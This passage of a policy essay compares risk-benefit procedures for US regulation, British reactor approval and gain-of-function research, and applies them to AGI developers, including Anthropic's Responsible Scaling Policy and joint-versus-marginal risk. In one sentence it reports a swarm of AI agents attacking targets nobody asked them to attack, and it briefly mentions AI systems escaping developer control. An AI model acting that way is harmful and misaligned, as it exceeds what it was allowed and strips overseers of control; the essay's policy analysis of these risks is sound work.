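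Morgenstern's later *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) made 34 before-and-after comparisons across nine case studies and similarly found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. He warned that the choice of cases might have biased the result. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Presume Much* argues that agencies generally inflate the benefits, "sometimes wildly so", to win support for their rules. The studies by Morgenstern and his colleagues don't show errors on that scale, though they cover few rules. The point about incentives is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to an AI developer assessing its own main product.

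These findings give only limited comfort about AGI, because the researchers mostly checked things that can be measured within a few years, such as equipment prices or pollutant quantities. A rule against rare disasters is much harder to check. The chance that none of the 40 plants would ever explode is 67% without the second valve and 82% with it. So if none exploded, an analyst would have learned very little about whether the valve worked or whether the 1% figure was right. A developer whose AGI had not yet caused a catastrophe would have the same trouble showing that its risk estimate was sound.

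### Who has to write the analysis

The duty to write all this falls on a government that wants to restrict something. If a federal agency proposed to limit the training of very large AI models, it would have to estimate the medicines and economic growth that people might lose, and argue that the gain in safety justified the loss. A company that wanted to train the same models would owe nobody an analysis under the order. (Congress and state legislatures are also free to pass laws without one.)

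The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. If nobody can tell whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the break-even figure, neither an agency nor a developer can make its case. Development therefore continues if the agency must show that a ban is worthwhile, but stops if the developer needs permission and must show that building is worthwhile.

The American arrangement is defensible for ordinary products. Most new products are harmless, studying each one would be expensive, and companies that cause damage can expect lawsuits. People also have some claim to go about their business without first proving that it benefits society. The defence is weak for any product that carries a serious risk of human extinction, because no court could compensate anyone afterwards.

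In October 2025, the research institute RAND published a study of what must be true for the benefits of different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify their costs. It applies the reasoning of the poisoned river to AI policy by calculating how much a measure would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe.

At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion (these rough figures are not RAND's). A safety measure costing $34 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 100,000. If it also delayed AI's benefits, and the delay brought the total cost to $3.4 trillion, it would have to lower that chance by one in 1,000.

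Thresholds this low seem to favour many precautions and should make a government hesitate before rejecting one as too expensive, but they don't show that any particular precaution works. An official can easily assert that a licensing scheme lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and no experiment could detect an effect that small. Stricter rules also don't always reduce AI's benefits. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well can be an advantage.

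### The British procedure for radiation

British law on ionising radiation puts the burden on the party that wants to proceed. Under *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004), nobody may introduce a new class of activity that exposes people to radiation until the government has found it "justified", meaning that its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health it may cause. The idea comes from an international body of radiation experts, which holds that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm.

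Since 2018 the regulations have also required the decision-maker to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the activity. The environment secretary, rather than the energy department that makes nuclear policy, therefore rules on new reactors.

The government judges the whole class of activity together, which can change the decision. ONR (2024), the independent nuclear regulator, describes a proposal to put small radioactive sources in household gas meters. The harm from one meter was almost negligible, but the government refused the proposal because a few million of them would not have been justified. A company that counted only its own share of the meters could have accurately reported a tiny marginal risk.

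### One reactor's application

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, the trade body for Britain's civil nuclear companies, applied for a decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. In its application, which runs to well over 100 pages, the association claimed a secure electricity supply and low carbon emissions as the main benefits. It said its case did not rely on an economic benefit, and admitted that the industry had underestimated building costs in the past. It weighed the benefits against radiation, waste, environmental damage, accidents, and the possible theft or misuse of nuclear material.

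Much of the carbon benefit depends on the choice of baseline. The association compared the reactor with gas plants that capture most of their carbon dioxide, because it thought the fair comparison was with another source that can run whatever the weather. Those plants would emit 90 to 221 grams per kilowatt-hour over their lifetime, and the association used a cautious figure of 10 grams for the reactor. Britain's nuclear stations supplied 37.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, and producing that much with the new reactors instead of the gas plants would avoid 3 to 8 million tonnes of emissions a year. But one study in the application gives a range of 3.5 to 12 grams for nuclear, wind and solar power together. If the real alternative were wind and solar farms with enough storage, the carbon benefit could be close to zero or negative, depending on the emissions from the storage. The association's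 choice is defensible, and because it published the figures, a sceptic can calculate how much the choice matters.

In its comments that September, ONR found few estimates of harm to health that were specific to this design. Most came from other reactors. The modelled dose to the public left out some sources of exposure, including stored waste and spent fuel. In a separate assessment of the design, ONR had judged the company's plan for a full analysis of accident probabilities inadequate at that stage, though it was confident the company could produce a proper one later. ONR advised Defra to ask for the doses and risks that people would face in an accident.

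Defra twice asked the Nuclear Industry Association for more information, and received it in January and May 2025. From October to December 2025, Defra asked the public whether the application contained enough information to judge the balance of benefits and harms (*Consultation on the Nuclear Industry Association's application for Regulatory Justification*, 2025). It also promised a second consultation on its draft decision.

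Forty individuals and ten organisations replied, and 70% of respondents thought the information was suitable. Others raised concerns about health risks, cost, the lack of a permanent site for the most dangerous waste, and possible terrorism. Defra answered them in its published decision.

The environment secretary approved the reactor in March 2026. Defra's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* lists large climate and economic benefits and a "very limited potential health detriment". Its figures on routine exposure are clear and persuasive. In normal operation, the most exposed member of the public should receive less than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, while the average person in Britain already receives 2.6, mostly from natural sources.

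Defra was much vaguer about accidents. It cited a study that put the cost of a large nuclear accident in Britain at tens of billions of pounds, but said that the radiological impact "cannot be fully quantified" because there are too many variables. It then relied on the reactor's safety features and the strength of British regulation. Defra also cancelled the second consultation, saying the evidence was strong enough to make it pointless. Yet Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) had planned to send the regulator its first set of dose assessments only on February 27, with further versions due in May and August.

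Defra could have said more about accidents without pretending to be precise. For example, if a large accident would cost £50 billion and the reactor runs for 60 years, the expected loss over that period is £3 million if the annual chance of an accident is one in a million, and £300 million if it is one in 10,000. Either figure might be small compared with the benefits, and the decision may well be right. But Defra never put the benefits and harms in common units, so readers can't work out what accident risk would have reversed the decision.

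Parliament then had to approve the decision. During the Lords debate on July 7, a peer asked how the reactor's electricity would compare in cost with other sources. The minister replied that the government had considered economic factors, but that this procedure does not determine cost-effectiveness (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Both Houses completed the procedure within a week. The approval therefore showed that Defra thought the reactor was better than no reactor, but it did not settle whether the reactor was the best use of the money.

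### What carries over to AGI

The British rules about who decides would apply well to AI. An AI developer that draws up its own risk-benefit determination and then approves it is like a reactor company acting as environment secretary. A government could separate the two roles and forbid the activity until the decision is made, even without a precise estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It could also follow the gas-meter precedent and judge the frontier AI industry as a whole. In its February determination, Anthropic instead considered what it adds to an industry that already exists.

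Most of the American steps would carry over too, since they don't depend on AGI resembling a valve or a reactor. A developer can describe a baseline, compare building now with building later, and publish a break-even probability even without a good estimate of the actual probability. It can also publish a draft and respond to comments.

The probabilities are harder to justify for AGI than for a nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Industry Association could point to around 20,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide, most of it with designs that share a great deal with the new one. AGI has no comparable operating record, and experience with weaker AI systems is only a partial substitute. The $10 million price of a life also becomes doubtful when everyone could die, because it reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves in a world that would continue without them.

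Defra could also leave gaps in its decision because its approval did not allow anyone to build a reactor. The operator still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning consent. At those later stages the company must also reduce risks further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that deliberately favours safety, according to Rolls-Royce SMR's *RR SMR E3S Case Chapter 24 ALARP Summary*. A decision on AGI could not leave the same gaps, because neither Britain nor the United States has a comparable series of licences for it. If a minister approved an AGI project on the understanding that the details of accidents could wait, there might be no later stage at which anyone had to examine them.

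Timing is also a problem. Engineers can analyse a reactor on paper before anyone loads the fuel, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A single decision before training would have to rest on guesses about the model's abilities, while a single decision afterwards would come too late to prevent any danger that arises during training or the developer's own use. A workable version would probably need at least two decisions, one before a large training run and another before anyone puts the model to use. The British regulations already allow a government to find an approved activity unjustified later and set a date by which it must stop. That power is useful for a reactor, which stays in one place, but would be much less useful for an AI system that had escaped its developer's control or whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, were already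 public.

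## What the review of gain-of-function research did and what it settled

Biologists have had a dispute much like the one over AGI. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, usually to learn how it might change in nature or to help develop vaccines and drugs. Most of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute is about a small number of experiments on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, where one laboratory accident might kill people all over the world. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding those experiments and then paid for a formal study of their risks and benefits. The episode is a fair test of how much such a study can settle.

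In 2012, two research groups published papers on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early. Critics doubted this and feared that the viruses might escape or that someone might copy them as weapons. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. After reports of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration announced its pause. The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (Selgelid, 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*).

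The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, had to recommend what should follow the pause. In May 2015 it issued a framework for the risk-benefit study, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, used to oversee the contractor (NSABB 2016). The contractor, a small Maryland policy analysis firm called Gryphon Scientific, had won the $1.1 million contract in March and released a 1,001-page report in December, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

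### One pandemic in 33 billion years

Scientists were already arguing over estimates of the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, based theirs on past infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment. They estimated that a laboratory doing this research had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory per year.

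Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies, started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby but concluded that his kind of work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. Their rate amounts to one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million. Selgelid quotes both results from a summary by Daniel Rozell.

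(In Rozell's summary, the low end of the expected deaths looks wrong. A 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, and the figure of 2,000 requires the higher probability. The slip hardly matters beside a gap of several million, but a reader can find it only because the inputs are public.)

Most of the gap comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumption that a laboratory doing these experiments is typical of the laboratories in the record. Fouchier argued that his was much safer because of its special precautions, including containment beyond the ordinary level 3 and vaccination of the staff against H5N1.

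Multiplying the effects of several precautions quickly produces very small risk estimates. If each of five precautions stops 90% of the accidents that get past the others, together they cut the risk by a factor of 100,000. But that assumes they fail independently. If one laboratory in 100 is so badly run that all five fail together, the average risk across laboratories falls by a factor of only about 100.

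Fouchier's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for his own laboratory, but a funding policy has to cover every laboratory that might do the work, including those with weaker oversight. Even for one laboratory, the possibility of a mistake in the calculation is more believable than his figure. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument about precautions is wrong, and the true rate in that case is one pandemic in 10,000 years, the overall risk is about one in 10 million a year, which is still small but 3,300 times Fouchier's estimate.

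### What Gryphon measured

Gryphon's study had three parts, which its leader described to the advisory board in Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The part on accidents was fully quantitative. It followed a chain of events from a failure in the laboratory to a pandemic:

risk = probability of an infection outside containment × probability that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak.

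Gryphon took its inputs from the scientific literature and filled gaps by interviewing laboratory workers, safety professionals and public health practitioners. It then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges, so the results were also ranges.

The part on misuse was only semi-quantitative, because nobody has good statistics on how often people steal pathogens or sabotage laboratories. Gryphon instead calculated that hostile acts would be as dangerous as accidents if one of them secretly infected a member of the public every 50 to 200 years. Based on how often comparable thefts and other acts had happened, it advised giving security as much consideration as accidents. A separate analysis looked at whether people could misuse published results.

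For the third part, on benefits, Gryphon collected the arguments on both sides from the published debate, contacted the people who had made them, and asked whether safer research could provide the same benefits. It reported the results qualitatively.

Throughout its study, Gryphon compared the risk of research on modified strains with the risk of research on wild-type strains, the forms found in nature. This is a reasonable baseline because laboratories already work with wild-type strains, and many of the alternatives to gain-of-function research use them. The comparison also removes some of the uncertainty. If nobody knows whether a laboratory has a serious spill every ten years or every 1,000, but the rate is the same for both strains, the ratio of the two risks doesn't depend on it. Poor data on laboratory safety seemed to rule out an absolute estimate of the risk, according to the National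 Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the summary of a symposium held that March.

Casagrande reported that very few laboratory accidents would start a local outbreak, even with a highly contagious influenza strain, and that most of those outbreaks would not become pandemics. Many of the modifications added little or nothing to the risk of a pandemic. Only the combination of easy spread and a high death rate would make an influenza virus a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain then known. For some seasonal influenza strains, stricter containment might offset the extra risk. These results narrowed the dispute by suggesting that most gain-of-function research could continue under ordinary safety rules.

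A ratio can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Casagrande told the National Academies symposium about one modified seasonal strain that would be two to three times as likely to escape as the natural strain and would cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, making it 20 to 30 times as risky. He said this was hard to interpret without a standard for how much risk to tolerate. If work with the natural strain causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year, a 25-fold increase brings the total to 0.25, and few people would object, but if it causes 1,000, the total rises to 25,000.

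Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did draw an absolute probability from Gryphon's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this type of American research would cause a pandemic. They also cited the report's estimate that a laboratory outbreak of natural influenza could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Even the lower probability is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

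Outsiders also improved the study. Gryphon had ranked the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic as the riskiest natural strain. At the board's January 2016 meeting, Kanta Subbarao of NIH presented evidence that people exposed to a more recent influenza virus had considerable protection against the 1918 virus. Gryphon redid the analysis, ranked a different historical strain riskiest and published the change. It could do so because each step of the calculation was explicit, so anyone could see which number the new evidence affected.

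Few people had time to do this thoroughly. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month before the meeting to comment on a thousand pages, and examined only the chapter on accidents.

### Benefits without a number

Gryphon said that methods for growing influenza viruses in larger quantities were the only way to improve vaccine production soon, and that some other gain-of-function work was essential for approving new drugs. It judged other benefits to be real but also available from other kinds of research. This difference matters under the standard that *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) took from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. Under that standard, researchers may endanger lives only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough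 to offset the risks and no safer method could provide them.

Corey Meyer, who led the assessment of benefits, told the symposium why she hadn't put the benefits on the same scale as the risks. The risks arise while scientists do the research, but the public health benefits come after an unknown delay and depend on many other things. She thought it might be possible to compare health benefits with the risks, at least qualitatively, but wasn't sure this was possible for the value of scientific knowledge. Casagrande added that estimating how likely any discovery was to lead to a health benefit at all was daunting, and harder than discounting future lives.

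Adam Finkel, a risk specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed. He said analysts could put benefits in the same terms as risks, and should report them with equal care. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a better vaccine, and the vaccine would save a million lives in a kind of pandemic that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected benefit is ten lives a year. If the chance of getting the vaccine could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the benefit ranges from 100 lives a year to one life every ten years. That thousandfold range is no wider than the range for accidental deaths implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures.

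Lipsitch told the symposium that Gryphon had overstated the unique benefits because safer experiments had already identified the important mutations. Without a numerical estimate of those benefits, the two sides could not argue about how far his point reduced them, only about whether a benefit was "critical". *New USG DURC policy*, from Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against the research, makes the related complaint that Gryphon never explained how to weigh the risks against the benefits. That is true, but the complaint applies partly to NIH's instructions, which asked Gryphon for data and not a verdict.

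### What the ethicist and the critics wanted instead

NIH had also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Selgelid set out eight considerations: how important the research question is, whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks, how far researchers have minimised those risks, how manageable the risks are, whether they are distributed fairly, whether the decision reflects the public's values, how good the evidence is, and how far other countries accept the research. He treated these as matters of degree rather than conditions a study must meet, so a study falls somewhere on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable.

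Selgelid wanted decisions to reflect the public's own willingness to take risks, which Gryphon's model could not measure, so better estimates might not have ended the dispute. For example, a project that will save 100 lives a year but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people passes an expected-value test, because its expected death toll is 50 a year. A public that is especially averse to catastrophes could accept all of these figures and still reasonably refuse the project. The weakness of Selgelid's spectrum is that a funder has to approve or reject each proposal, and the spectrum doesn't include a cutoff for deciding which.

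Several speakers at the symposium thought a decision rule was missing. Louis Cox, a risk analyst, wanted the government to state in advance what information would lead it to fund a project, reject it or ask for changes. He also warned against accepting a risk merely because people already accept larger ones. That warning applies to any study that uses existing research as its baseline. Kara Morgan of Battelle, a research organisation, argued that deciding is a social process, so the procedure matters as much as the analysis.

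Charles Haas of Drexel University, who helped plan the symposium, made what seems the most practical criticism. He said Gryphon could have used the accident data, poor as they were, to put bounds on the absolute risk. Even a wide range would have shown whether the worst plausible case was tolerable. Haas also observed that nobody had decided what level of risk would be acceptable, so even a precise estimate would have left the government unsure what to do.

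### From case-by-case review to a ban

The advisory board treated Gryphon's study as one of four inputs, along with existing policy, ethics and the views of interested groups (NSABB 2015). In its draft recommendations, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, and that the government should not allow some studies if the benefits didn't justify the risks. The board also proposed seven principles for funding decisions. One required the benefits to justify the risks, and another ruled out an experiment if a safer and equally effective method could answer the same question.

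The board had therefore accepted the study's main distinction and left the hardest judgement to whoever would review each proposal. This was sensible in one respect, because experiments differ so much that a verdict on the whole field would have been crude. But it meant the $1.1 million study did not establish whether the dangerous subset of experiments was worth doing.

Even defining that subset was difficult. The draft covered a study only if it could be expected to produce a pathogen that was highly transmissible, highly virulent and better able to spread among people than strains already in circulation. Lipsitch pointed out that the ferret experiments had eventually met only one of these three criteria, so the draft would not have covered the work that started the controversy. The board reduced the criteria to two in its final report.

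According to NSABB (2016), the board took up its final recommendations in May 2016, and the White House was to write a policy to replace the pause. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects, and NIH lifted the pause after a little over three years. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) looked back on the study in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* and called for more of the basic research on laboratory safety that Gryphon had lacked.

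The new reviews were hard for outsiders to check. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that HHS told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects there were and how it managed the risks, but did not share this information more widely.

COVID-19 then made the subject far more contentious. A new policy in May 2024 required special review for more experiments, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal (*Science*, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). It was due to take effect in May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024).

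That same month President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and calling for another new policy. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that such research "does not protect us from pandemics". Reason (2025), which quoted him, reported in September that the deadlines for the new policy had passed with nothing issued. Ten years earlier, Gryphon's study, which NIH had paid for, had called some gain-of-function research critical for vaccines and drugs.

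The replacement came on July 20, 2026. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as work that could bring about any of seven listed outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Its first paragraph says that the benefits do not outweigh the risks in some clear cases, but the policy estimates neither. A footnote adds that any help towards medical products "should be weighed" against the harm. The ban therefore depends on weighing risks against benefits, as the previous system did, and scientists still have no agreed way to do this.

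For research that might fall under the ban, the scientist and a review group at their institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. A new independent body then examines both documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would address some of GAO's complaint. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it could also exempt an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating an exceptionally deadly strain, even though that small chance might be the whole reason for concern.

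The policy gave agencies until October 18 to set up the independent body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspension lasts until both the guidance and the review system are in place. It covers 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter controls, as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American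 Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

### How far AGI resembles a virus experiment

NIH had funded some of the disputed research, so it was not a neutral client. But it hired another organisation, Gryphon, to do the analysis, and Gryphon would not have lost its main business if it had found the risks unacceptable. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist seeking funding helps to write the assessment, and an independent body then reviews it. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, which its own executives approve, corresponds only to the scientist's part of that procedure.

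Gryphon could also assess experiments separately. A government can fund research that speeds up vaccine production and refuse to fund an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. AGI is much harder to divide this way, because the general ability that would let a system design drugs might also let it design weapons or evade its developers' control. The closest equivalent is to build narrow systems for particular sciences, which would provide some of the benefits of AGI with less of the danger.

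Laboratories have decades of accident records, yet two competent analyses of the same records produced risk estimates that differed by a factor of millions. Casagrande told the symposium that life science laboratories lacked the data on human error that the nuclear, chemical and transport industries have. AGI has no accident record, so an estimate of its risk will probably depend at least as much as Fouchier's did on assumptions about whether safeguards work and whether they would all fail together.

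An AI developer would be tempted to use Gryphon's choice of baseline, because it could then report that a new model is only slightly riskier than the last one. Cox's warning applies more strongly to AI because new models come out in quick succession. If each model is 20% riskier than its predecessor, the tenth new model carries about six times the original risk, even though each comparison with the previous model shows an increase of only 20%. A developer could avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline and also publishing a range for absolute risk, as Haas wanted.

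The pause is the hardest part to copy. The government could stop the disputed experiments by withholding its own money, and the viruses did not change during the eight months of Gryphon's study. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that federal policy still generally did not restrict such research, apart from rules on certain listed agents. A Senate committee has approved the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a review board by law. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so stopping it would take legislation or an agreement among the developers. Without a pause, eight months is long enough for companies to release new models, and a study of AGI could be out of date by the time people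 read it.

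## Stating the decision and what would happen without the developer

The British government compared a new reactor with no new reactor, and Gryphon compared modified viruses with natural ones. An AI developer also has to choose a comparison, and "Should we build AGI?" can refer to at least four decisions. In the table, "the frontier" means the developers with the most capable models.

| Decision | Comparison | Who could decide |
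|---|---|---|
| Should anyone build AGI? | A world in which nobody builds it | Governments, or all the developers together |
| Should this company stay at the frontier? | The same industry without this company | The company |
| Should it train its next model? | Its existing models and whatever its rivals release | The company |
| Should it train that model now or later? | The same model after a delay, with or without a delay by its rivals | The company, alone or with its rivals |

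The same facts can give different estimates of added risk, depending on whether we imagine one developer leaving or all of them. Suppose five developers are working towards AGI and the total probability of catastrophe is 20%. If any one of them left, it would be 19%. If all five left, it would still be 2%, because somebody else might build something dangerous. Each developer can truthfully report that it adds one percentage point, but the five together add 18, so their separate reports leave out 13 points.

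They are missing because when one developer leaves, the other four do most of what it would have done. Similarly, if two arsonists set fire to the same barn, each can correctly say that it would have burned down without him.

The developers' separate calculations can leave out benefits in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, so that each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of one unit, and suppose the world would lose 1.5 units of expected benefit if any one developer left. Every developer passes its own test, because 1.5 is more than the one unit of expected loss it adds. The industry as a whole adds 18 units of expected loss, and whether it passes depends on the total expected benefit of AGI, which none of the five calculations includes. The industry is worth having if that total is 30 units, but if it is 10, the world would be better off with none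 of the five developers, even though each passed its own test.

The Shapley value, a standard method in cooperative game theory, would divide the whole 18 points among the developers by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. The five developers in the example are identical, so each would get 3.6 points. That seems a fairer measure of responsibility than one point, but it is a poor guide for a company deciding alone whether to leave, because its departure would still lower the risk by only one point.

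A company-level case therefore needs to be accompanied by a joint case. The joint case would estimate the total risk with all the developers and with none, estimate the total benefit, and consider the alternatives that would require developers or governments to act together. Any developer could draft one and let the others dispute its numbers.

A case for the next model is narrower still, and it can hide how small increases in risk compound from one model to the next. Frontier Voices, an online compilation, quotes Chris Painter of METR on this "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment causing alarm.

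### The argument that rivals would build it anyway

Anthropic's argument for its own existence is about whether the company should be at the frontier. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

This is often called the replaceability argument. By itself, it shows only that leaving would do little good. In the example, it explains why the risk falls by only one point when a developer leaves. To argue that its departure would raise the risk, say to 21%, a developer also has to show that it makes the other developers safer or displaces a worse one.

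Even a developer that can show this has not addressed the joint question. Suppose four of the five developers each add a point and the fifth removes one. Their accounts then total three points, which leaves fifteen of the eighteen unexplained.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, because he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. But he thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies denied autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Democracies could then gain a few years' lead and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

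A cost-benefit case would have to quantify "nearly as fast". If Anthropic's departure would delay AGI by only a week, the company is almost completely replaceable. A year's delay could matter much more, because Amodei (2026) later estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent making models safer, before they reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

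By the time he wrote that, in September, he had concluded that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, having developers in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

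Amodei deserves credit for changing his mind, but the change shows how unreliable a baseline can be. An analyst who had relied on the January essay would have given a joint slowdown almost no chance. Eight months later, the heads of two competing companies were speaking well of one. The chance may still be low, because speaking well of a slowdown commits them to little and Amodei still thinks an outright pause is infeasible and undesirable. Even so, a cost-benefit case should give a joint slowdown a probability and a range.

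### How Anthropic's policy handles competitors

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* turns the replaceability argument into a procedure. Anthropic doesn't want to pause while careless developers continue, so it allows itself to appeal to marginal risk, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes an answer to the joint question, since developers could avoid many of them if they all slowed down.

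Anthropic has extra duties when it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier, and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive.

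These are sensible topics, and the clause usefully separates existing models from more advanced ones. But Anthropic does not have to estimate what the total risk would be without the company, or compare staying at the frontier with leaving and campaigning for a joint limit. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the industry's risk is "high", so it can avoid the extra duties by choosing a milder word.

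Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the policy came to depend more on competitors' behaviour. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version starts from weaker commitments, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if its competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to retain a promise to pause that the company probably wouldn't honour. They add that if Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Some of that incentive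 remains under the new policy.

The promises tied to competitors are in an appendix, and two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety, again delaying as needed. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

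None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the duty to match the careful ones. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

### The race to the top

In reply to people who compare building AGI to rolling dice, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. He argues that a company that does these things well can make the total risk lower than if it had never existed, and he thinks Anthropic's record supports this.

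Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

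This is believable, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see. A company might publish a safety framework to avoid losing three good candidates, but is unlikely to pause a model's training for six months for the same reason.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the inequality for Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, a bigger lead therefore increases both *s*, the risk that Anthropic removes through its research and example, and *a*, the risk that it adds by speeding up other developers. The strategy works only if *s* increases by more than *a* does.

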